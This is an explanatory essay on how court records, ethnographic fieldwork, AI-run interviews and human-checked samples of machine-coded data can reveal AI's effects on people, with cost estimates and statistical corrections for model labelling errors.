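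Discovery has also made private information about AI companies public. *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026) reports that newly unsealed filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI included passages from co-founder Greg Brockman's diary. Musk's lawyer later questioned Brockman in court about a 2017 entry in which he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman testified that his stake in the company was worth almost $30 billion, according to *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). No survey or usage report would have revealed the diary entry or the size of his stake. But Musk's lawyers chose the entries to win a case, and few people who want to know how an AI company makes its decisions can afford to sue it.

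Companies can also keep evidence out of public files by asking a judge to seal it. In 2019 Reuters found that judges had sealed evidence about public health or safety in about half of 115 large US product-liability proceedings. Companies can settle on condition that the other side keeps quiet, and only about 1% of federal civil cases reach trial. They can also require private arbitration, in which a paid arbitrator decides the dispute, usually without a public file. The labor scholar Alexander Colvin estimated in 2018 that about 60 million US workers were subject to this requirement. If an employer's software dismissed one of them unfairly, the evidence would probably never reach a court.

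### PACER, RECAP and the price of a transcript

The US federal courts charge for access to public files through PACER, an electronic system. The fee has been 10 cents a page since 2012, up to $3 for most documents. Judges' opinions are free, and so is light use. Fees brought in about $146 million in 2016, or about 45 cents per US resident. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that the judiciary had spent some of this money on things the law did not allow, and the government later settled with users for $125 million.

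At ten cents a page, following one lawsuit costs little, but a researcher who wanted to know how often people sue over automated decisions might need 10,000 complaints of 20 pages each, which would cost $20,000. Courts can waive the fee for researchers who ask.

RECAP, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, helps researchers avoid some of PACER's fees. When someone with its browser extension buys a document on PACER, the extension adds a copy to a free public archive. That copy stays available even if the court later changes its own website. However, the archive mainly holds documents that someone chose to buy, so it covers famous cases well. A researcher who treated it as a random sample of litigation would repeat the mistake of the big vaccination surveys, which were large but unrepresentative. PACER also excludes state and county courts, which handle nearly all evictions, divorces and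 small debts.

What people say in court is more expensive to preserve. A transcript from a federal court reporter costs a little over $4 a page at the slowest delivery speed, so a day of testimony that fills 200 pages costs more than $800. Many courts can't find enough reporters. In Los Angeles, more than half a million family, probate and civil hearings had no word-for-word record between January 2023 and mid-2024. A parent who loses custody at such a hearing has little to show an appeals court unless she paid for a private reporter.

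### The dispute over Courtsdesk

In England and Wales, finding out which cases are being heard has often been the hardest part of following the courts. In 2020 a small company, Courtsdesk, began turning the lists and results that magistrates' courts sent to journalists into a searchable archive. These courts handle most criminal cases. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Case*, Courtsdesk's founder, Leahy (2026), counts 4.8 million records and more than 1,500 journalists who used them. In November 2025 the courts service, HMCTS, told the company to stop receiving data and delete what it had.

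The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, gave the government's reasons in Parliament in February 2026. She said Courtsdesk had passed data on at least 700 cases to an AI company, potentially including the addresses and birth dates of defendants and victims (Hansard, 2026). The agreement with HMCTS prohibited this. She stressed that the dispute concerned court lists, not the courts' own records, and that journalists could still get the lists from HMCTS. In a written answer, *Law Reporting*, Sackman (2026) added that Courtsdesk had agreed to keep the data for no more than six months.

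The privacy concern is serious, since a leaked address can put a victim in danger. But the ministry had not reported the matter to the data protection regulator, because its own data officer advised that it fell below the threshold. Opposition MPs also doubted that the official lists were an adequate substitute, citing a figure that only about 4% were accurate. Leahy says that the AI feature was a carefully built test, and that Courtsdesk's data showed 1.6 million cases heard without advance notice to the press. He has a business to defend, but HMCTS had no comparable record to contradict him, and Courtsdesk's archive had become an outside check on the courts.

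Courtsdesk considered asking a court to review the order, at a cost of up to £150,000, but decided it could not take the risk. On February 18, one day before the planned deletion, the government asked the company to wait. Courtsdesk's lawyers, Bristows (2026), called this a reversal. According to Hansard's *Transparency in Court Proceedings*, Sackman had met the company by mid-March, and it could apply for a new license.

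HMCTS has since made access easier in some ways. All criminal court lists have been free online since April, and in July the government opened a free license for analyzing court data in bulk. A panel chaired by a judge reviews applications. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services* (2026) lists conditions including a ban on sharing the data with language models and a limit on how long users may keep it. The time limit could be the bigger obstacle for research. If it were as short as the old six-month limit, nobody could lawfully use the lists to follow a change over ten years.

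Under HMCTS guidance (2026), anyone who processes the lists by computer needs a license, but a person who reads them does not, however many she reads. At 30 seconds a record, reading 4.8 million would take one person more than 20 years. But she could read a random sample of 5,000 in about a week, enough to estimate, for instance, how often courts leave the charge off the list.

### Invented citations

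AI has entered the courts most visibly through filings that cite cases no court ever decided, submitted both by lawyers and by people without lawyers. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that it listed about 1,600 cases from 35 countries in June 2026. By October 10, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the US, according to the software company Vaquill (2026).

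Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The count therefore also grows when judges check more carefully or more people send him examples, so its rise of more than a third in about four months does not measure how much more often AI invents citations. The count also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, and calculating a rate would require the total number of filings in which people used AI.

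A false citation in a brief affects the argument, but the brief is still an accurate record of what the lawyer filed. A clerk can find the mistake in a minute by looking up the case, though the other side has to pay someone to check. Specialist legal research tools reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, though newer versions have since replaced the ones it tested.

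Mistakes in a judge's ruling are more serious, because other courts may rely on it. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew or replaced rulings that contained errors such as invented quotations. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. Lawyers in the cases spotted the errors within days in Mississippi and after about three weeks in New Jersey. The corrected Mississippi order replaced the faulty one on the public docket, so anyone who wanted to compare them needed a copy of the original from elsewhere.

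| AI error | What it changes | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A brief cites a case that doesn't exist | The argument | The other side or the judge's staff, by looking it up |
| A research tool misses a relevant case | The argument, and perhaps the ruling | A lawyer who searches in a different way |
| A ruling contains a false quotation | The record of what the court decided and why | The side that lost |
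| A transcript contains a wrong word | The record of what a witness said | Someone who was there or has the recording |

Opponents catch false citations well because they gain by exposing them and need only a database to check. They are much less likely to catch a missing precedent, because if both sides use the same research tool and it misses the case, neither has reason to suspect the omission. The check also fails when only one side has a lawyer, which is normal in eviction and debt cases, or when a tenant doesn't come to the hearing and so never looks up her landlord's citations.

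### Machine transcripts

Software that turns speech into text could solve the shortage of court reporters. Engineers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substitutes, deletes and inserts, and N is the number of words actually spoken. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five leading commercial systems on interviews. The average error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Today's systems are considerably better, but the gap shows why a single average is a poor guide to how a court's software will treat a particular witness.

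Human court reporters, like transcription software, often make mistakes with African American English. In *Testifying while black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues played recordings of it to 27 Philadelphia court reporters, whose certification requires 95% accuracy. The reporters transcribed about 83% of the words and about 60% of the sentences correctly. On this evidence, a recording is a better check on a machine transcript than a human transcript, which is a poor one because humans and machines tend to fail on the same witnesses.

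The word error rate also counts every error equally. If a witness says "I never signed it" and the software drops "never", that is one error in perhaps 50,000 words that day, or 0.002%, but it reverses her testimony. Her lawyer will probably notice if the case is about the signature. No one pays that much attention to a remark that seems unimportant now but that a researcher might want in ten years.

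Newer systems make a different kind of mistake. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI's Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody spoke to about 1% of the audio segments tested. An invented sentence is harder to notice than a garbled word because it reads like the rest of the transcript. Keeping the audio makes all these errors correctable and costs very little. Many courts have never done so, and Sackman told Parliament that the government is only now introducing recording in magistrates' courts.

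### What eviction filings measure

Thousands of case files can show a social change that no single case reveals. No federal agency had kept a national count of eviction cases, but Princeton University's Eviction Lab collected tens of millions of court records on evictions. *Estimating eviction prevalence across the United States* (Gromis, Fellows and colleagues, 2022) uses these records to estimate that landlords filed about 3.6 million eviction cases a year between 2000 and 2018.

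Not every filing leads to an eviction, though. The 3.6 million cases involved about 2.7 million households, so roughly a quarter were repeat filings against the same household in the same year. Some landlords file every time the rent is late, as a way to collect it, and many of those tenants pay and stay. The files also don't always show how a case ended. In *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (2021), Porton, Gromis and Desmond found that 22% of the records they studied were ambiguous about the outcome or misrepresented the tenant's history.

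Many evictions never reach a court. The sociologist Matthew Desmond had interviewers survey about 1,100 Milwaukee tenants at home between 2009 and 2011. Of the forced moves the tenants described, 24% were formal evictions through a court and 48% were informal, as when a landlord paid a family to leave or took off the front door. The rest followed foreclosures or condemned buildings. Court records alone would have missed about three-quarters of the forced moves.

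Court records can also get the trend wrong, because the share of disputes that reach court can change. Suppose 100,000 tenants fall behind on rent each year and landlords take 20% of them to court. If software makes filing cheaper and the share rises to 25%, filings go up by a quarter even though no more tenants are behind on rent. In 2020, governments restricted evictions, and filings fell steeply while millions of people lost their jobs. *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (Rose, 2026) reports that county court claims in England and Wales in the second quarter of 2026 were the highest since the quarterly figures began in 2009. That could reflect more unpaid debts or creditors who have become quicker to sue.

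Settlement also distorts the outcomes. Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the two sides tend to settle when they can both predict who would win, so mostly close cases go to trial. If the law shifted heavily toward landlords, tenants with weak cases would give up earlier, and the share of trials that tenants won might hardly change. A researcher using win rates to track the balance of power between people and companies could miss a large shift for the same reason.

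Lawsuits over automated decisions would be even harder to interpret. A person appears in the count only if they learn that software was involved, lose enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and have not agreed to arbitration. The NEH plaintiffs sued over lost money and learned of ChatGPT's role only afterward, so at first their case would not have counted as one about AI. To estimate what is missing from court records, interviewers could adapt Desmond's method and ask a random sample of people refused a job, loan or benefit whether anyone explained the decision, whether they challenged it, and, if not, what stopped them.

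## Ethnographic fieldwork and AI interviewers

When people hand their judgment to software and nobody objects, there is no lawsuit and so no court file, but an ethnographer might still see it happen. Ethnographers spend months among the people they study, watching what they do, taking notes and asking them about it. In participant observation, they also do some of the work themselves. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students worked regular shifts as junior analysts in a security operations center, an office that monitors an organization's computers for attacks. They earned their colleagues' trust by handling the same alerts as everyone else.

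AI can now conduct fieldwork interviews with far more people than any ethnographer could meet. However, it cannot as easily find out about things people do but would not think to mention.

### A year with a cancer-treatment planner

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed an AI tool through its first year of routine use at a hospital system with five sites in North America. The tool, which they call RadPlan, proposes radiation doses for cancer patients. Doctors, physicists and dosimetrists (the specialists who draft treatment plans) then review and adjust the doses. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff explained their thinking as they worked. Forty-two people took part, including eight administrators.

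RadPlan was a success by the hospital's measures. Planning was 15% faster, the plans were slightly better, and staff said they felt more confident. But a dosimetrist who normally drafted three or four plans by hand now often stopped after one or two because RadPlan's proposal looked good enough. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without the tool. One administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

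A questionnaire in the early months would have recorded the rise in confidence, and the hospital's performance figures did not cover plans that nobody drafted. Software could count such things, and staff later proposed an alert for plans that someone had approved with a single click. But somebody had to notice the habit before anyone knew to count it.

The evidence for the change in habits is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. The researchers watched people work, but mostly relied on staff's own reports that their skills had declined. In an informal exercise, they asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, which took longer than it used to. They also had no comparison hospital, and when staff raised concerns, they changed the tool they were studying by adding a display of who had made earlier decisions and why. Staff said the display helped them resist following the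 AI blindly, so the study can't show how far their vigilance would have slipped without the researchers' intervention.

Some staff resisted on their own. One made a plan a week without RadPlan to stay in practice, and another ran a weekly bet, for coffee, on what RadPlan would propose. Researchers elsewhere have found people firmly in charge of the AI. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced programmers, and reports that the programmers planned the work themselves and checked everything their AI agents produced. People may check more carefully while a researcher is watching, though that extra care is harder to keep up when the observation lasts a year instead of an afternoon.

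### When the logs are wrong

Amazon's warehouse software calculates each worker's speed from the time between barcode scans. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), workers describe how they get around it. Someone shelving ten copies of a book can scan one copy and the shelf ten times, then put all ten away at once. One worker printed the barcodes for items and their locations so that she could scan them without walking between shelves. Friends scan an item for each other during breaks so that the system doesn't record idle time. One interviewee said that managers also edited the records to hide hours that made them look bad.

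An analyst, human or AI, with complete access to these logs would have calculated a precise work speed that matched nobody's actual pace. However, the study can't show how common the tricks are, because Cheon interviewed 16 workers she had met through online forums and never watched anyone work inside a warehouse.

Office records can mislead in similar ways. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who deliberately put mistakes into AI-written text so that it passes as their own, and people who skip meetings because an AI system takes notes. A project lead complained that the notes left out some assigned tasks and invented others. As fewer people attend, fewer can correct the notes, and a researcher who relied on them would repeat the mistakes.

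Recording conversations is a cheaper way to see how people treat a machine's advice. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. A database might show that scores and decisions were weakly related, but not whether anyone had talked about the score.

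### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

Anthropic's conversation logs revealed much more about what people used Claude for than about how it affected them, so the company built a version of Claude that interviews people. Anthropic says researchers set the goals, then Claude drafts questions, conducts the interviews and returns the results for analysis. The company first tried it on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists.

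In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. Claude asked everyone a fixed list of questions and improvised follow-up questions. It then sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations. A small team at Anthropic analyzed the answers after identifying details were removed.

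The most common main hope was to do better work (18.8%), and 81% of people said AI had already taken a step toward what they wanted. People worried about unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). One person, talking about where to draw the line, said "it feels like Claude is drawing the line".

No team of human interviewers could have reached so many people in a week. Anthropic calls the study the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* finds the claim plausible, since an earlier benchmark, a genocide archive, holds between 52,000 and 59,000 testimonies. Participants were also frank. A Ukrainian soldier described turning to AI with dead people nearby, and a South Korean user admitted losing a friend after confiding in Claude instead. But no human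 interviewer asked similar people the same questions, so the study can't show that participants told Claude more than they would have told a person.

The percentages describe Claude users who agreed to an interview, not the public. Anthropic later found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. People who distrust AI companies may well be less willing to be interviewed by one.

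Claude may also have shaped the answers. Many people began by talking about productivity, then spoke of family or free time when Claude asked what being more productive would make possible. Anthropic treats the later answer as the underlying hope, but the question could equally have prompted it, since few people would say they want to answer emails faster for its own sake. Human interviewers ask leading questions too, but a thousand of them would not all lead in the same direction. Because Claude conducted all 80,508 interviews, a bad habit of its could affect every one.

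Reading all the interviews at ten minutes each would take one person more than six years. Claude therefore did most of the collection and classification, which makes the result an AI-produced account of what people think about AI. Outsiders may be better able to check such work in future. For interviews completed after March 23, 2026, Anthropic says it may share the data with selected researchers or journalists, and may combine people's answers with summaries of how they use Claude. The combined data could show, for example, whether people who say they rarely rely on AI for personal decisions are right.

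### AI and human interviewers compared

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human interviewers by randomly assigning 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI system or one of two trained interviewers who were not experts. The students discussed a time when they had needed help with their studies.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
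| Average number of questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Average time to write the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Characters the student wrote, in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI system collected more text in about the same time because it asked more questions. The differences in answer length and specificity could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points in specificity. People may have skipped questions because they find it easier to refuse a machine, or because they got tired of its follow-ups.

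The comparison put both human and AI interviewers at a disadvantage. The humans sat in the next room and typed, so they couldn't use their voices or presence to put people at ease. The AI was a small model that anyone can run on their own computer, and it malfunctioned so badly on the first day that the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day. Newer models would probably do better. Guven and colleagues still recommend expert human interviewers wherever a project can afford them. They also cite earlier arguments that AI interviews produce better data than an open question on an ordinary survey form, which is plausible because a form doesn't allow follow-up questions.

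*InterviewPlayground* (2026) tested five AI interviewers on 450 people and on simulated participants to see whether the simulations predicted the results with people. Testing on simulations is cheap, but simulated people tend to hold more consistent opinions than real ones. A developer who chose the interviewer that worked best in simulation might therefore get one that works badly with people who contradict themselves.

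Even a good interviewer hears only what people say at the time. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at Berkeley, spent eight months observing a technology company with 200 employees and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Counts, in an interview for the university, that people described a sense of momentum while using AI, but some felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. An AI interviewer could catch this contrast by questioning the same people every week, which would be expensive with human staff. Ye also watched how people organized their days and saw work spread into lunch breaks and evenings, which an interviewer would have had to know to ask about.

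### The qualitative researchers' statement

In 2025, 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries signed *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter by Jowsey, Braun and colleagues. Its main example was reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher reads her material repeatedly, develops themes from it and considers how her own background affects what she sees. *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) summarizes the letter as arguing that AI cannot make meaning, that qualitative research needs people to do it, and that AI harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it. The last objection is ethical and would apply to AI in any kind of research.

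The other objections combine two claims that need different answers. One is that AI analyzes interviews badly. Researchers can test this by giving the same transcripts to a model and to experienced human analysts, and the objection will weaken if models improve. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, disputes the letter on this point, arguing that researchers who use AI carefully find that it can make meaning.

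The other claim is that the researcher's own interpretation is the method. A researcher might read forty interviews with town clerks, change her mind about what losing control means, and go back with new questions. A model could give her a flawless list of themes without her rethinking anything. No test of accuracy can refute this claim, because it is about the purpose of the research.

Several replies accept part of the letter but reject a complete ban. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) warn that a ban would isolate qualitative research from developments elsewhere. In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer point out that generative AI covers many models, including open ones that scholars can adapt. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's worries about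 meaning and bias but would distinguish AI-led from human-led analysis.

Greenhalgh's distinction is the most useful for someone who wants a non-AI channel. A fieldworker could let software transcribe her recordings and still decide for herself what they mean. Letting a model choose which passages she reads would be riskier, because she might never see the remark that would have changed her mind.

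The claim about interpretation is most convincing when nobody yet knows which categories matter, as with the first signs of disempowerment. It is a much weaker reason to sort 80,000 answers by hand into existing categories. But if the themes depend on the researcher, another researcher could reasonably find different ones, so a disagreement between a fieldworker's account and an AI-produced one would not by itself show that the AI was wrong.

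### What a year of fieldwork costs

The US National Institutes of Health set the stipend for new postdoctoral researchers at about $62,000 in 2025. If pay makes up 70% of the cost of employing someone, as assumed earlier for reporters, a junior fieldworker costs about $89,000 a year, or $43 an hour. A year of fieldwork might require another year of analysis and writing, so the study would cost about $178,000, excluding travel and university overheads.

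An AI interview with 31 questions might cost about 30 cents to run, far less than a $10 payment to the interviewee. This assumes that the model rereads the conversation before each question and uses 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) at $3 per million.

| What the money buys | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| One year of fieldwork and one year of analysis | $178,000 |
| A half-hour chat with a human interviewer, including half an hour of preparation | $53 |
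| A half-hour chat with an AI interviewer | $10.30 |

One field study would therefore cost as much as about 17,000 AI interviews. The saving over human interviewers is large when volunteers are easy to find, but it matters much less when recruiting each person costs hundreds of dollars, as it can in a random sample of home addresses.

A fieldworker spends only a small part of her time watching and listening. *A quality of mercy is not trained* (2025), a study of how a Canadian hospital schedules surgery, lists 82 hours of shadowing clerks, 27.5 hours of meetings and 35.4 hours of interviews, which add up to less than four weeks of full-time work. Much of the rest goes into gaining access, writing notes and analysis. Ehsan and colleagues spent months advising on AI projects with nothing in return, because clinicians at first saw the researchers as agents of the technology that might replace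 them.

### Access, speed and repetition

Nobody can order a company to let an ethnographer observe it for a year. Cheon and Erickson did not seek a partnership with Amazon because they expected it to restrict what they could report. Many workers who were approached directly refused to talk, citing non-disclosure agreements, or did not believe that Cheon was independent of the company. The hospital that used RadPlan let researchers in, but its data rules allowed them to publish only a reconstructed version of the screen. Organizations that admit researchers may also be the ones with the least to hide.

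Researchers who study more places usually see less of each. For MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), researchers spent three years holding interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, and found that different industries were using AI on similar problems. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* points out that such comparisons involve less checking against what people do. Placing a fieldworker in each of fifty organizations would cost about $4.5 million a year, roughly 6% of what the Bureau of Labor Statistics spends on the household survey. Fifty organizations would still be too few to estimate how common a practice was nationally, and the money would not guarantee access.

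Fieldwork is slow to reach readers. Cheon began observing Amazon workers in September 2020, and the paper appeared in November 2025. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) draws on fieldwork at an English welfare organization that ended in May 2023, although the team had published some of it earlier. Interim reports shorten the delay. Ye, for example, published early results in Harvard Business Review while her research was in progress.

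Checking someone else's fieldwork is hard, partly because researchers keep the people who talk to them anonymous. Ehsan and colleagues attribute quotations to physicists numbered 13 and 14, but their table lists only 12 physicists. This is probably a labeling mistake, but readers can't check it without knowing who the speakers were. The fieldwork also can't be repeated, because RadPlan's first year at that hospital has passed.

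A later researcher can sometimes study the same place again. In 1974 the sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago, then realized that another sociologist, Donald Roy, had worked in and studied the same plant thirty years earlier. Burawoy compared their accounts to describe how managers' control over workers had changed, though he had to allow for Roy's greater experience of factory work. A fieldworker could make such a comparison possible in 2056 by leaving her notes in an archive, with the names sealed until then.

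## Checking machine-coded data with a human-coded sample

An ethnographer can see how one office defers to its software, but finding out how common this is requires classifying records from thousands of offices. A language model can do that cheaply, and people can check its work with a human-coded sample, a random subset of the records that they classify themselves and compare with the model's labels. A few hundred careful human labels can then be used to correct for errors in a million machine labels, whereas in the US jobs report a nearly complete count corrects a smaller survey.

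### Correcting a million labels with 500 human codes

Suppose a researcher has a million letters in which public agencies refused someone a benefit, and wants to know how many fail to name an official who could change the decision. A model reads all the letters and marks 30% as naming no such official. The researcher then picks 500 letters at random and has people code them without seeing the model's answers.

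| The 500 letters | People: nobody named | People: official named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: nobody named | 110 (22%) | 45 (9%) | 155 (31%) |
| Model: official named | 10 (2%) | 335 (67%) | 345 (69%) |
| Total | 120 (24%) | 380 (76%) | 500 |

In this sample the model overstated the share by 7 percentage points, because it wrongly marked 9% of the letters and missed 2%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct for such errors by taking the machine's average over all the records and adding the average human-minus-machine difference in the sample:

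30% + (24% − 31%) = 23%.

The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, depends almost entirely on how much the differences vary from letter to letter. Each difference is −1 for a false positive, +1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.09 + 0.02 − 0.07², or about 0.105. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.45 points. The human codes alone would give an estimate of 24% with a standard error of 1.9 points. Reducing that error to 1.45 points would take about 870 human codes, so the million machine labels improve precision about as much as 370 more human codes would.

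The researcher can make the estimate more precise by adjusting how much the model's labels count. *PPI++* (2023) gives them a weight estimated from the sample. A weight of 0 leaves out the model's labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. For the letters, the best weight is about 0.68, and the estimate becomes 23.3% with a standard error of 1.29 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses the model's rates of true and false positives. A simple version gives 22.7% for the letters. The choice of formula therefore matters much less here than having the human codes.

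The correction requires no knowledge of how the model works, so it can be used with commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect. Angelopoulos and colleagues relate it to the difference estimator, an established tool of survey sampling. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the model's predictions must be independent of the data used to correct them. If the researcher rewrites her instructions until the model's labels match the coders' on these 500 letters, its errors will look rarer there than they are in the other 999,500, so she needs to test her instructions on separate letters.

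### What it costs to find a small bias

A bias of 7 points is easy to find. The number of human codes that gives an 80% chance of detecting a smaller bias *b*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.105 / b²,

provided that the differences vary as much as they do in the example. Halving the bias quadruples the work. The costs below assume two minutes a letter and the $43 an hour estimated earlier for a junior fieldworker.

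| Human codes | Smallest bias with an 80% chance of detection | Coding time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 points | 3 hours | $140 |
| 500 | 4.1 points | 17 hours | $720 |
| 2,060 | 2 points | 69 hours | $3,000 |
| 8,200 | 1 point | 273 hours | $11,800 |

Reading all million letters would take one person about 16 years and cost $1.4 million. But a local newspaper or a doctoral student could run a check that finds large errors, and even the most sensitive check in the table costs far less than a year of fieldwork.

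Slow change takes longer to detect, because each year's estimate has its own error. Suppose the share of letters that name nobody rises by 1 point a year and the researcher codes 500 new letters each year. If she compares only the first and latest years, the share must rise almost 6 points for her to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, which would take about six years. If she coded 2,060 letters a year, it would take about three years.

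### How an accurate model can invent a trend

Correcting the overall average isn't enough if the model's errors differ between groups or years. Suppose 20% of the letters named nobody in both 2015 and 2025. The model catches all of these, but it also wrongly marks another 2% of the 2015 letters and 12% of the 2025 letters, perhaps because agencies have changed their wording. It is right 93% of the time across the two years, but its labels show a rise from 22% to 32% even though the true share didn't change.

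Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a similar problem. With labels that were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals in a later analysis contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, replaces each machine label with

g + (R/π) × (Y − g),

where g is a prediction of the human code based on the machine label and other facts about the document. Y is the human code, R is 1 if people coded the document and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that they would select it. If 500 letters come from a million, π is 1 in 2,000, and each error in the sample counts 2,000 times because it stands for the errors in 2,000 letters. The corrected value for a single letter is meaningless, but averages and comparisons between years come out right, apart from sampling error.

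The researcher must know π for every document, and it must never be zero. Anthropic's researchers deliberately weighted their 50 test conversations toward severe cases, so the sample could support this correction only if they had recorded each conversation's chance of selection. The sample can be very small. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with 25 human codes, the method's intervals had more than 86% correct coverage on all 17 tasks tested. But the intervals would not be very informative with so few codes. In the first example, the share of letters would be 23% plus or minus 13 points.

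### How often model-coded data lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often labeling errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models redo 37 coding tasks from 21 social science datasets. They then used the models' codes to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are further right on economics than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human codes.

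The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest ones about 50%. The models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. Careful prompting hardly helped, since the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. Models also led to wrong conclusions on tasks where human coders agreed perfectly, so a researcher could not rely on a task being easy for people.

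Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking" (LLM stands for large language model), whether or not it is deliberate. Doing it deliberately is easy. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human codes showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. An agency that wanted flattering figures could try several models and publish the result it liked. It would not have to alter a total, as someone may have done in Argentina, and every label would be genuine model output.

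The risk is probably lower than 31% for large effects. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and errors were most common close to that threshold. Using 1,000 human codes and no model still gave the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. The newest models they tested were from the GPT-4o generation, which much stronger models have since replaced.

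Newer models have not removed the problem. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), stronger models were less biased, but one still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers being compared, while a much smaller model changed 32%. Models also err in different directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that a researcher who switches models midway could therefore reverse her conclusion without changing her analysis. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even leading models disagree enough for the choice of model to affect later results.

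In tests by Baumann and colleagues, human codes gave the best protection against errors. With 100 human codes and no model, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model codes without correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human codes alone did better than every method that used a model.

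This appears to conflict with the theory behind *PPI++*, in which a well-chosen weight should make the combined estimate at least as good as the human codes alone. One likely reason is that the theory applies to large samples, while a researcher with 100 human codes has to estimate the correction from those same 100. She can guard against this by publishing the human-only result beside the corrected one. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the correction has gone wrong.

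Deliberate manipulation needs another remedy. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report every combination they try. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) instead proposes registering the analysis for the next model, because researchers can't check in advance whether a model that doesn't exist yet will give the result they want.

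### When a machine can at most halve the human work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much human work a machine judge can save. They studied one model judging another's answers as right or wrong. If ρ is the correlation between human and machine judgments, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human codes by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²),

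however many machine judgments it uses. Suppose also that the judge agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the other model answers correctly. Then ρ² cannot exceed one half, and the judge can at most halve the number of human codes needed. In their experiments with yes-or-no judgments, the saving stayed below that limit except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

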